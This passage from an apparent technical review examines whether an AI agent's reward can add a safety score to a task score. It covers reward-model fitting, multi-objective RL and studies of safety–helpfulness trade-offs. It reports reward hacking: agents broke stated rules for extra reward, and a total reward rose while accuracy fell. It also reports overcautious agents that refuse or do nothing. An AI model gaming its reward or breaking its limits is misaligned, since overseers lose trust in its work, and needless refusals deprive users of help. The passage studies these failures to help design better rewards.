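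*Beyond Arrow* pooled accuracy and efficiency measures and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The criterion was lenient, since a subject counted if any three of the six measures produced even one cycle among any three models. Machine evaluators may also behave like a pool of measures. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes cycles in a language model's choices to several competing orderings, each of them consistent.

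Preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose the answers imply a score gap of 2 between a and b, 2 between b and c, but only 1 between a and c. The order is clear, but additive scores would require a gap of 4 between a and c. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits such data into a part that scores explain (here gaps of 1, 1 and 2) and a part that circulates (here 1, from a to b to c and back to a). A cycle appears only when the circulating part dominates. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) keeps the circulating part as an extra term. This term helps an analyst describe the data, but training an agent still requires one number per output.

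Pooling can overrule a majority even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose three of five evaluators rank a clean failure first, a fix with a minor breach second and a fix with leaked passwords last. The other two rank the minor breach first, the leak second and the clean failure last. The clean failure beats each of the other options by three votes to two. But at the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so if the data contain every pair equally often, options with more total wins get higher scores. The reward model therefore ranks the minor breach first, with seven wins to the clean failure's six and the leak's two.

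*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that preference learning implicitly ranks options by total wins, a method known as the Borda count, whenever the data omit something that affects the answers, such as who answered or which objective they had in mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure above, passing over an option that beats every other head to head, among the known defects that reward models inherit from the Borda count. Common data sets do omit the objective. *Helpful or Safe?* describes how a widely used version of the UltraFeedback data reduces four separate scores to one chosen and one rejected response, so one response must be labeled the winner even when helpfulness and safety conflict.

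### Hiding a cycle from the model

A reward model can only distinguish responses that its internal features distinguish. If two responses have the same features, they get the same score. Let p be the true share of evaluators who choose one response over another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model. The loss in excess of the unavoidable noise then splits exactly into two parts:

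excess loss = E[ D(p ‖ p̃) ] + E[ D(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr)) ],

where Δr is the difference in reward. To see why, write log(p/σ) as log(p/p̃) + log(p̃/σ), do the same for 1 − p, and average over pairs that look alike. The first part is the cost of a coarse representation. The second is the cost of forcing what the model does see into a single score.

The three raters show how the sources of loss trade off. If a model's features don't distinguish a, b and c, every comparison averages to a 50% split, so using a single score adds no loss and the representation adds 0.057 per comparison. If the features do distinguish them, the representation adds no loss, but the single score adds the same 0.057 because it can't represent the cycle that the coarser features averaged away.

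Removing cycles is not a good reason to coarsen a reward model's features. A model with finer features can always give equal scores to responses that a coarser model merges, so its best achievable loss is never higher. Coarser features don't make the evaluators agree, though they may help prevent overfitting when data is limited.

### When only the sum fails

The ranking of nine outcomes that violates double cancellation has no cycle, so a reward model that can score each outcome independently can reproduce it. The model cannot reproduce the ranking only if the designer defines the reward as a safety score plus a task score, which leaves four free numbers instead of eight.

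*Do reward models encode what their labels claim* describes ArmoRM as a reward model that combines 19 labelled components, including safety and helpfulness, with weights that depend on the task. When the weights are fixed, the total reward is a weighted sum of the components. It can still express a non-additive preference if one component, such as helpfulness, itself depends on safety, but then that component's label no longer describes a separate attribute.

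Since no sum reproduces the ranking, every additive reward must get something wrong. Here are three that make few errors:

| Safety scores (s0, s1, s2) | Task scores (t0, t1, t2) | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 3.8 | (s0, t1) and (s1, t0) |
| 0, 3, 7 | 0, 3.5, 5 | (s1, t2) and (s2, t1) |
| 0, 1, 3.5 | 0, 2, 5 | (s0, t2) and (s1, t1); (s0, t2) and (s2, t0) |

Each scale with one error gets a close trade-off wrong. The scale with two errors gives 5 to an agent that leaks the passwords and fixes the bug, and 3.5 to one that does neither.

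That last, dangerous scale gets the most pairs wrong. But agents may seldom both leak passwords and finish the job, so suppose the data compare pairs involving that outcome, (s0, t2), 10 times each and all other pairs 100 times each. The dangerous scale then gets 20 of the 2,880 comparisons wrong, the fewest possible for an additive scale, while each of the others gets 100 wrong. Its accuracy is 99.3%, and it would be the same on a test set drawn in the same proportions.

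The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends on the size of each error as well as the number of errors. If evaluators never make mistakes, the fit has no finite solution. Their ranking never places an outcome above one with a higher total on the plain scale f = 0, 1, 2 and g = 0, 1, 2, so stretching that scale keeps making their answers more probable. Only the five comparisons between outcomes with equal totals limit the fit, and their score gaps converge to finite values. In the table, a positive gap agrees with the evaluators and a negative one reverses their preference.

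| Evaluators' judgement | Gap if all pairs are equally frequent | Gap if (s0, t2) pairs are a tenth as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| (s0, t1) beats (s1, t0) | −0.53 | 1.42 |
| (s1, t2) beats (s2, t1) | −0.53 | 1.42 |
| (s1, t1) beats (s0, t2) | 0.53 | −5.05 |
| (s2, t0) beats (s1, t1) | 0.53 | 2.20 |
| (s2, t0) beats (s0, t2) | 1.06 | −2.85 |

With equal frequencies, the fit slightly reverses both close trade-offs, because two small errors add less to the loss than one large one. When the dangerous outcome is undersampled, the fit confidently makes the same two errors as the dangerous scale above. It predicts a 94.5% chance that an evaluator prefers the leak with a fix to the clean failure, although every evaluator prefers the clean failure. The reversal begins when pairs involving (s0, t2) appear in the data less than √2 − 1, or about 41%, as often as the other pairs.

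Oversampling serious violations would protect that judgement, but the model would then get other pairs wrong. As long as the designer keeps the sum, she can only choose which judgements the model gets wrong. To test whether the sum is causing the errors, she can fit a separate score for each outcome to the same comparisons, without requiring the scores to be sums. If these scores predict new comparisons clearly better, the additive form is causing errors. If they do no better, the remaining errors have other causes, such as disagreement between evaluators or random slips.

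### Worse on both counts, yet rewarded more

A linear reward restricts the sum further, because the safety and task scores are fixed in advance and fitting sets only a weight for each. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a response that is better on both scores can still fail to get a higher reward. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) build on this result in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treating each principle, such as helpfulness or low toxicity, as a voter that compares responses.

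A simplified version of their construction has three responses. Two thirds of the labels go to the safer response, and one third go to the response that does better on the task.

| Response | Safety | Task | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 2.53 | 0.47 |
| R | 3 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The two principles disagree on every pair, so the safer response wins two thirds of the time, whether it is safer by 1 or by 3. A linear reward can match the best-fitting scores exactly, but only if it weights safety and the task at −1 each and adds a constant of 4. A new response with safety 0.1 and task 4.1 is better than P on both, but its reward is −0.2, which is lower than P's.

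Hollender and Kraiczy prove that such a reversal can occur even when the data include the unanimous comparison, if the two responses are close together. They explain that common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, have more influence on the weights. More flexible rewards don't remove the problem, because for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters, some data set still produces a reversal. These are constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often a large network trained on ordinary data would fail. For linear rewards, the problem disappears in an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, although the fitted reward can still contradict a majority. When the features are only a safety score and a task score, requiring positive weights is an easier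 fix.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an exact test for whether any linear reward can match a set of preferences. Such a reward exists unless the comparisons can be given nonnegative weights, at least one of them positive, that make the weighted sum of the winners' features equal the weighted sum of the losers' features. This is the general cancellation condition with features in place of levels.

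When no linear reward fits all the preferences, the fitting method affects how many the reward reverses. Nasipuri and colleagues compared two methods on 500 questions from a data set in which five people ranked four machine-written statements on each topic. A linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 17.5% of the majority preferences and 2.2% of the unanimous ones. A linear reward fitted with a method that penalizes each pair the reward fails to separate reversed 1.4% and 0.4%, respectively. These rates are for the preferences used for fitting, so they don't show which reward would do better on new statements.

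### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one network

A violation of double cancellation does not rule out a neural network that reads the whole response, because such a network need not add up separate scores. The two objectives may still interfere with each other during training. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a public data set with separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using six networks from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, three random seeds, and three kinds of training data. The first two columns below average the models' accuracies over 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks. The last two show results on the two halves of XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses and answers when it should.

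| Training data | Helpfulness tasks | Harmlessness tasks | XSTest: should refuse | XSTest: should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 44% | 71% | 99% | 6% |
| Helpfulness only | 51% | 31% | 12% | 91% |
| Both | 50% | 61% | 86% | 64% |

Tanwar and Atanasova's main measure is retention, the share of test items answered correctly by at least one specialised model that the mixed model also gets right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks, which they take as evidence of interference. But high retention is very hard to achieve. Two specialists that always give opposite answers will between them get every two-way choice right, and no single model can match that. On XSTest, the harmlessness model favours refusing almost regardless of the request, and the helpfulness model favours answering. The mixed model averages 75% over the two halves, compared with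 about 52% for each specialist, so it has learned a distinction that neither of them makes. Mixing does lower the harmlessness average, to ten points below the specialist's, but it hardly changes the helpfulness average.

Their experiments inside the networks give more direct evidence. The sets of neurons most active for each objective overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

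They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model and recorded whether the two transplants moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so the specialists seem to use the same neurons in conflicting ways. On helpfulness tasks, the average of −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, is too close to zero to support the same conclusion.

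The conflict could come from the evaluators' preferences, the mix of training data or the small size of the networks. HH-RLHF cannot show whether an additive scale exists for those preferences, because its helpfulness and harmlessness labels come from separate comparisons rather than from grading each response on both.

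## How do agents behave when trained on a misstated sum?

A reward that adds a safety score to a task score may use the wrong weight, or it may have the wrong form, so that no weight would work. Either mistake can produce an agent that breaks rules or does nothing. A learning algorithm can also produce such an agent if it fails to find the best policy for a correct reward. So when a summed reward gives bad results in an experiment, we can't conclude that safety and task success lack an additive scale.

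### What the weight does to the best policy

Suppose a designer's preferences are additive, and the coding agent can follow one of three policies. The agent's reward is the task value minus a penalty for each serious violation.

| Policy | Chance of a violation | Task value | Best if the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 11% | 10 | below 40 |
| Careful | 1% | 6 | between 40 and 600 |
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 | above 600 |

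If a penalty of 200 matches her preferences, she wants the careful policy. With a penalty of 30, the agent learns the quick policy instead, because it adds 4 units of task value and only 3 units of expected penalties. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent does nothing, because even the careful policy loses 10 units in expected penalties and gains only 6. For a language model, doing nothing often means refusing.

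Raising the penalty from 39 to 41 cuts the violation rate from 11% to 1%, but raising it from 41 to 599 has no further effect. A designer who tunes the penalty by trial and error may see no effect for a long time and then a complete change of behaviour, even though her reward has the right form.

Algorithms that adjust the penalty during training can also make the penalty weight jump, even when the policy stays the same. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a fixed policy with average cost c and a cost limit d. The standard rule picks the penalty weight λ that minimises λ(d − c). This weight is zero if c is slightly below d, and the largest allowed if c is slightly above d. The paper's method adds a quadratic term so that the weight rises smoothly.

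### Policies that no weight selects

A policy is on the trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other available policy is better on one objective and at least as good on the other. Suppose three policies have these safety and task scores:

| Policy | Safety | Task | Weighted sum, with weight w on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10w |

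All three are on the frontier, but no weight selects B, because either A or C scores at least 5 for any w. On a graph, B lies below the straight line from A to C, so the frontier curves inward there. If B scored (6, 6) instead, it would have the highest score for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

The usual reply is that nobody needs B, because an agent that flips a coin between A and C averages (5, 5), which beats B on both scores. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result that, for discounted rewards, the average scores achievable by policies that depend only on the current state form a convex set. So if the agent can randomise, the frontier has no inward curve and every policy on it is optimal for some weight. But other policies may be optimal for the same weight. At w = ½, A, C and every mixture of them score 5, so the weight doesn't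 single out the even mixture, just as no penalty singled out the coin toss in the cost-limit example.

The reply also assumes that only averages matter. If the scores of A, B and C don't vary between runs, the coin toss makes every run either completely unsafe or completely useless. A designer who wants every run to be moderately safe and moderately useful could reasonably prefer B. Her preference would rule out a weighted sum of these scores, but not every additive scale. If we add the square roots of the scores, B gets 4, while A and C each get 3.16.

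*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested weighted sums on Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In the version with an inward-curving frontier, 11 weight settings failed to recover the curved part. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks several trade-offs at once instead of combining them into one number, missed only one solution. These results reflect which policies the environment offers and how the algorithms search for them. The experiment didn't involve anyone's preferences, so it can't show whether preferences have an additive scale.

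### Replacing the weights with another rule

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes Chebyshev scoring, which can select policies like B. The designer picks an ideal point and ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall from it, smallest first. With (10, 10) as the ideal and equal weights, A and C each fall short by 10 on one objective, while B falls short by 6 on both, so B ranks first.

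But Chebyshev scoring also left considerable gaps in the Deep-Sea Treasure experiment. One difficulty is that standard algorithms learn an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows, and a nonlinear score can't be split into a sum like this. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) finds that a smoothed version of Chebyshev scoring handles inward-curving frontiers better than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when the frontier also has breaks.

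Thresholds can fail too when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a two-stage delivery must succeed at least 88% of the time. Each stage has a fast route that succeeds 90% of the time and a slow one that always succeeds. An agent that checks the threshold stage by stage takes the fast route in the second stage, because 90% is enough. That forces it to take the slow route in the first stage, even if the fast route would have saved more time there. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows a threshold method choosing a policy with a worse average outcome than the desired one. A weighted sum can't find the desired policy in that example either.

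A designer can also rank the objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for this. One algorithm learns a separate value for each objective, keeps the actions whose safety value is within a tolerance τ of the best, and picks from these the action with the highest task value. It converges to a safety-first policy if τ is smaller than every gap between the values of two actions, but designers generally can't know those gaps in advance. With a larger τ, the total loss of safety can approach τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision allows a total loss of up to 1.

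Skalse and colleagues' other algorithm improves task performance while keeping safety close to the best level it has found. Each update combines the two objectives in a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Weighted sums can therefore help train a safety-first agent even when no fixed weights express its goal. Skalse and colleagues guarantee that the final policy is safe, but not that the agent behaves safely while learning.

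Later work has kept the ordering but changed the methods. *LPPG-RL* (2025) projects each policy update to keep it consistent with the higher priorities. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies the ordering to agents that learn from a fixed data set, and cites work on the shortcomings of threshold methods. The theory came only in 2025, when Shakerinava and colleagues proposed their Safety First axiom.

### A safety reward that also contains other people's goals

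Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, varied the weight in six simulated control tasks. In three, a ball had to reach a target, run or circle without entering forbidden areas. In the others, a simulated robot had to move quickly in a given direction without breaking a speed limit. Simulated users with different goals compared stretches of behaviour, but they all applied the same penalty of 10 for each unsafe step. Lin and Brown fitted a single reward r̂ to everyone's comparisons and trained agents on

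(1 − ω) × new task reward + ω × r̂, with ω from 0.1 to 1.

The table gives averages over the six tasks. A task reward of 1 matches an agent that had access to the true safety signal, and a violation level of 1 matches an agent trained on the task alone.

| Training reward | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Combined with r̂, ω = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined with r̂, average over all ω | 1.07 | 0.35 |
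| The same, with ten times more data from one goal than from each of the others | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Combined with a reward learned only from safety comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The right weight depended on the task. At ω = 0.5, the running ball earned the full task reward without violations. At the same weight, HalfCheetah, one of the robots, earned only 44% of the full task reward and still broke the speed limit, though about a tenth as often as the agent trained on the task alone.

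Lin and Brown define the ideal policy as the one that maximises the sum of the task reward and the true safety reward. The agent in the last row of the table also uses a sum, and it nearly matches the agent with the true safety signal. These results therefore don't show that an additive scale is missing. The problem is r̂, which mixes the safety rule with the users' own goals, so raising ω also gives those goals more weight. With unbalanced data and ω = 0.9, agents stayed safe on every task but did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's goal.

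Lin and Brown learn a set of safe skills from the comparisons and train a controller to combine them for the new task, so they don't have to choose ω. One version of this method scored 0.93 on task reward and 0.03 on violations. They also report that a safety penalty larger than 10 significantly harmed exploration. A penalty that is too large can therefore interfere with learning even when it wouldn't change the best policy. The evidence comes from simulated users and three random seeds.

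A small language test shows how a safe agent can look overcautious. The agent chose between two responses about pets, and the task reward did not account for harm. Trained on the task alone, the agent earned 95% of the possible reward and chose a harmful response in 24% of cases. Adding r̂ with ω = 0.25 lowered the rate of harmful choices only to 22%. The skill-based agent never chose a harmful response but earned only 75% of the possible reward. Half the test pairs contained a harmful response. If that response had the higher task reward in half of those pairs, a completely safe agent could have earned at most 75%.

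### Adding the signals before or after learning

In *VADAR*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using the same sum. In their simulation, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position while keeping clear of a round obstacle. The task reward is +5 when the block covers at least 95% of its target and −1 at every other step. The safety reward falls from 0 to −5 as the agent or the block nears the obstacle.

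The standard method adds the rewards and learns to predict their total, while VADAR predicts each reward's future total separately and adds the predictions when it updates the policy. A run counted as a success only if it finished the task without a collision.

| Safety weight | Rewards added before learning | Predictions added after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1 | similar to VADAR at small weights | similar success at both weights |
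| 5 | near-zero success | moderate drop |
| 10 | near-zero success | some progress |

At first sight, the collapse at weight 5 looks like an agent that has become too cautious to do the task. But the two methods pursue the same goal. Write Q_task and Q_safety for the exact future totals under some policy. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

Q_task + λQ_safety = the future total of (task reward + λ × safety reward).

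Saxena and colleagues prove this for any fixed weight λ, so the gap between the methods must come from how they learn. They suggest that separate predictions are easier to learn because the targets don't change with λ. Another possible cause is that VADAR caps the target for the task prediction at 15, while the standard method doesn't. Saxena and colleagues say the methods differ only in when the addition happens, but their pseudocode also includes the cap. Either way, the experiment shows that learning is difficult, not that an additive scale is missing.

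### Safety and helpfulness along one line

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) trained four open-weight language models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Many requests are legitimate but leave out something important, such as the new dose when the user asks to increase a patient's medication. Other language models graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

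He used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without fitting a separate reward model. He trained models on safety pairs, on helpfulness pairs, on one and then the other, or on pairs ranked by the average of the two scores. Compared with their starting points, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. A straight line explained 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77), and even training on the average produced a result on that line.

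This line describes the trained models and does not show the best trade-offs available. Across the runs in the training data, safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01). GPT-5.1, whose runs were part of that data, scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness from one grader. The four starting models scored 1.39 to 1.74 for safety and 2.17 to 2.69 for helpfulness.

The rule for selecting pairs may explain why training on the average did not find such behaviour. Plaut kept a pair only if the two averages differed by at least 2 points. Since no average exceeds 3, the worse response had to average 1 or less. These are typical scores from his paper:

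| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse completely | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Complete the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 |
| Offer clear options before acting | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Gather information, then act safely | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With these scores, neither a refusal nor a successful unsafe run could appear as the worse response. In one run, a model guessed the missing dose and scored 1 and 3. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 and 2. The averages, 2 and 2.5, rank the two runs sensibly, but they are so close that the selection rule removes the comparison, which would teach the model to ask. Plaut says that the combined training may have had too little data.

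The order of training also mattered. When safety training came first, about 84% of the safety gains remained after helpfulness training. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains remained. These results come from one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models, so they can't show whether other agents would behave the same way.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, offer another explanation, that the prompts themselves are one-sided. They trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on prompts about safety, prompts about helpfulness, or both:

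| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| One after the other, 16 sampled responses per prompt | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| Both together, 16 sampled responses per prompt | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training on safety or helpfulness alone made the model worse at the other, but training on both together improved both. Huang and colleagues report that helpfulness under joint training stopped improving at around 54%, even with 64 sampled responses per prompt. On pure safety prompts, more than 30% of responses received the lowest helpfulness grade, and the model could satisfy the safety objective with a stock refusal. Rewriting the prompts so that each called for both safety and useful help raised the average score by 4.6%.

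One-sided prompts also make the data useless for testing an additive scale. If a prompt allows only safe, unhelpful answers or unsafe, helpful ones, the data cover just two of the four combinations of safety and helpfulness, and some sum of a safety score and a helpfulness score will fit any preference between those two.

### A simple penalty that worked

Shen (2026) provides contrasting evidence in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. He trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on tasks where breaking a stated rule earns more task reward. In one family of tasks, the agent completes jobs using its own computation and a limited number of external requests. Exceeding the limit raises the task reward because the extra requests produce more real work. Every task can be completed within the rules.

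The safety-trained agent received the task reward minus 1 if it broke any rule during the run. For a general penalty λ, the best rule-abiding run beats every violation exactly when

λ > (best reward with a violation) − (best reward without one).

Shen then varied the agent's permission while keeping the task and its scoring the same. The table shows results from 48 attempts for each model under each permission level:

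| | Base model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Restricted: violation that provably paid | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Restricted: work done, from 0 to 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| More requests allowed: work done | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

When trained on the task alone, the agent learned to break rules to get more work done, even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded doing so. After 128 updates on such a mixture of tasks, 97.9% of attempts on the restricted request tasks contained a rewarded violation.

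The penalty stopped those trades without making the agent idle. With restricted permission, the agent did slightly more work than the base model, and when it was allowed more requests, it used them. It still broke a rule in 4 of the 48 restricted attempts. None of those violations provably earned more than the best run that followed the rules, so they look more like mistakes than trades.

Shen's results show that a sum can train an agent that is both safe and useful. They don't show whether finer grades of safety would fit an additive scale, because his safety score has only two levels, violation or no violation, and double cancellation can fail only with three or more. The environment also makes the penalty easy to apply. A program detects every violation, and because the task score has a maximum, some finite penalty is always large enough. Shen tested one trained policy for each condition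 and does not know whether larger models would respond the same way.

Penalty training carried over only partly to new rules. On 32 unfamiliar tasks where the required evidence changed during the run, the penalty-trained agent completed 89.1% of attempts safely, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on the task alone. When an approval message created new obligations, the rates were 62.5% and 27.1%. Both agents did nearly all the work in that test, so most failures were broken rules rather than unfinished tasks. The penalty-trained agent had never trained on tasks of this kind, so its failures probably reflect poor generalisation more than the additive form of its reward.

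## Can rescaling the two scores repair the sum?

Tuning a penalty or a weight multiplies one score by a constant. A designer can also rescale the scores nonlinearly. If her tools give a run the safety score x and the task score y, she can pick two increasing functions F and G and train on F(x) + G(y). This is the search for f and g again, because f(s) is F applied to the tools' score for safety level s. If the tools rank the levels in the same order she does and give different levels different scores, she can get every increasing f and g this way.

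On a finite grid, therefore, some pair of transformations reproduces the designer's ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies all the cancellation conditions, so she can check whether rescaling will work before trying any formula. For example, no rescaling can reproduce the ranking of a designer who accepts one step less safety for one step more task success but refuses the same trade over two steps.

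Taking the logarithm of each score can repair the sum when weighting the scores can't, as in this example. Suppose the three levels of each attribute score 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the designer ranks runs by the product of the two scores. Each cell gives the product, then the sum of the two base-10 logarithms, with 1 added to each logarithm to avoid negative numbers.

| | t0 failed | t1 partial | t2 complete |
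|---|---|---|---|
| s0 serious violation | 0.01 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 1 |
| s1 minor breach | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.25 / 1.40 | 0.50 / 1.70 |
| s2 clean | 0.10 / 1 | 0.50 / 1.70 | 1 / 2 |

Adding the logarithms of the two scores reproduces the product's ranking exactly, but no weighted sum of the original scores can. If the weights add up to 1, (s1, t1) always gets 0.5, while the weighted sums for (s2, t0) and (s0, t2) add up to 1.1. At least one of those two therefore gets 0.55 or more and ranks above (s1, t1), although the product ranks both below it.

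*C-MORAL* (2026) found a similar difference when training language models to improve several properties of a molecule at once. Training on the arithmetic mean of the property scores made the models worse than they were before reinforcement learning. Nonlinear rules such as the geometric mean largely avoided this. The geometric mean ranks outcomes the same way as a sum of logarithms.

Logarithms need positive scores. If s0 scores 0 instead of 0.1, the product is 0 whatever the other score is, and no transformation of the separate scores can make their sum reproduce it. Analysts sometimes replace zeros with a tiny number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI tokens, raises any value below 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁹ before taking logarithms and reports a negligible effect on other scores. In a safety reward, however, the choice of minimum matters a great deal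 when runs involve chance.

### What changing the weight can do

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and w for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering w from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems. Only w = 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute the weak response to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Any positive w below 1 ranks the four possible outcomes the same way, with a long correct answer above a short wrong one, so within that range w only sets how much accuracy the model should give up, on average, to produce more short answers.

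They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their own training method, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The new reward is a gate rather than a sum of separate scores, because brevity counts only when the answer is correct.

Their method also rescales each reward before adding, by subtracting the average for a group of answers to the same question and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short. Being short is then worth 4 and being correct is worth 1.9, so a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one. If 15 are correct and 8 are short, the long correct answer scores higher. The method usually improved training, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed f and g.

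A related proposal is to change the reward weights during training. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) first trained models with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Their method raises the weight of whichever reward lags, fluctuates or stalls. For one 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.7% with changing weights and 37.5% with fixed weights.

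But the unweighted average of the accuracy, format and length scores was higher with fixed weights (75.4) than with moving weights (66.8). If the designer had valued the three equally, fixed weights would have served her better. More likely, she cares mostly about correct answers, and equal weights didn't reflect that. Changing the weights during training can steer it away from a bad result, but each update still uses a weighted sum, and the successive sums don't represent a single ranking.

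### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a particular curve from a stated goal: the model should give responses that are good on every property. A response counts as good on a property if a rater would prefer it to a reference response. In the Bradley–Terry model the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the two responses. They train on

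u = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂_ref),

with one term for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

The logarithm comes from the training method, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(u/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty. If u is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on both properties, the multiplier is that probability raised to the power 1/γ, which is the intended reweighting. If raters' judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are also independent for a given prompt and response, that probability is the product of the probabilities for each property. Its logarithm is then the sum above, and in this sense adding the transformed rewards acts as a logical AND.

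The first two rows below are their example. The last two apply the same formula to a refusal and a harmful answer.

| Response | Chance of being good on helpfulness | Chance of being good on harmlessness | Sum of raw rewards, relative to references | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 99% | 45% | 4.39 | 45% |
| Bare refusal | 1% | 99% | 0 | 1% |
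| Harmful answer | 90% | 5% | −0.75 | 4.5% |

The raw sum scores the balanced and lopsided responses equally, while the transformed sum ranks the balanced one higher. But unlike the raw sum, the transformed sum also ranks the harmful answer above the bare refusal. It works like a logical AND, which treats both properties alike, so a useless response can rank below a harmful one. The transform suits a designer who wants both properties at an acceptable level and cares little about improvement beyond it. It doesn't give safety priority, and it can't act as a gate because every probability stays above zero.

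The independence assumption can also fail. If half the raters find a response helpful and half find it harmless, then half may find it both, or none may, depending on whether they are the same raters. No function of the two scores can distinguish these cases, as Wang and colleagues recognise when they introduce the assumption.

The researchers trained two small reward models on the two halves of HH-RLHF, then used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. A larger reward model scored the responses, and a response counted as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both properties. They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of nine weights. The transformed sum produced more wins, both in reinforcement learning and when they sampled up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the highest-scoring one.

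The second comparison is stronger evidence because it involves no training that could go wrong. In it, no single weight on the raw scores did as well as the transformed scores. But the test favours the method, because it requires beating the median on both properties, and the transformation is designed to reward doing well on both. The result therefore shows that the transformation serves its stated purpose, but not that people make trade-offs this way.

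Subtracting the reference was essential. In a test on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid without it did worse than the raw reward. Because the reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, it can add any constant to all the scores for that prompt. The constant doesn't change how a plain sum ranks the responses, since it shifts them all equally, but it does determine whether a response falls on the steep or flat part of a curve. Wang and colleagues note that the choice of reference plays the same role as the weights in an ordinary sum.

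### A curve from economics

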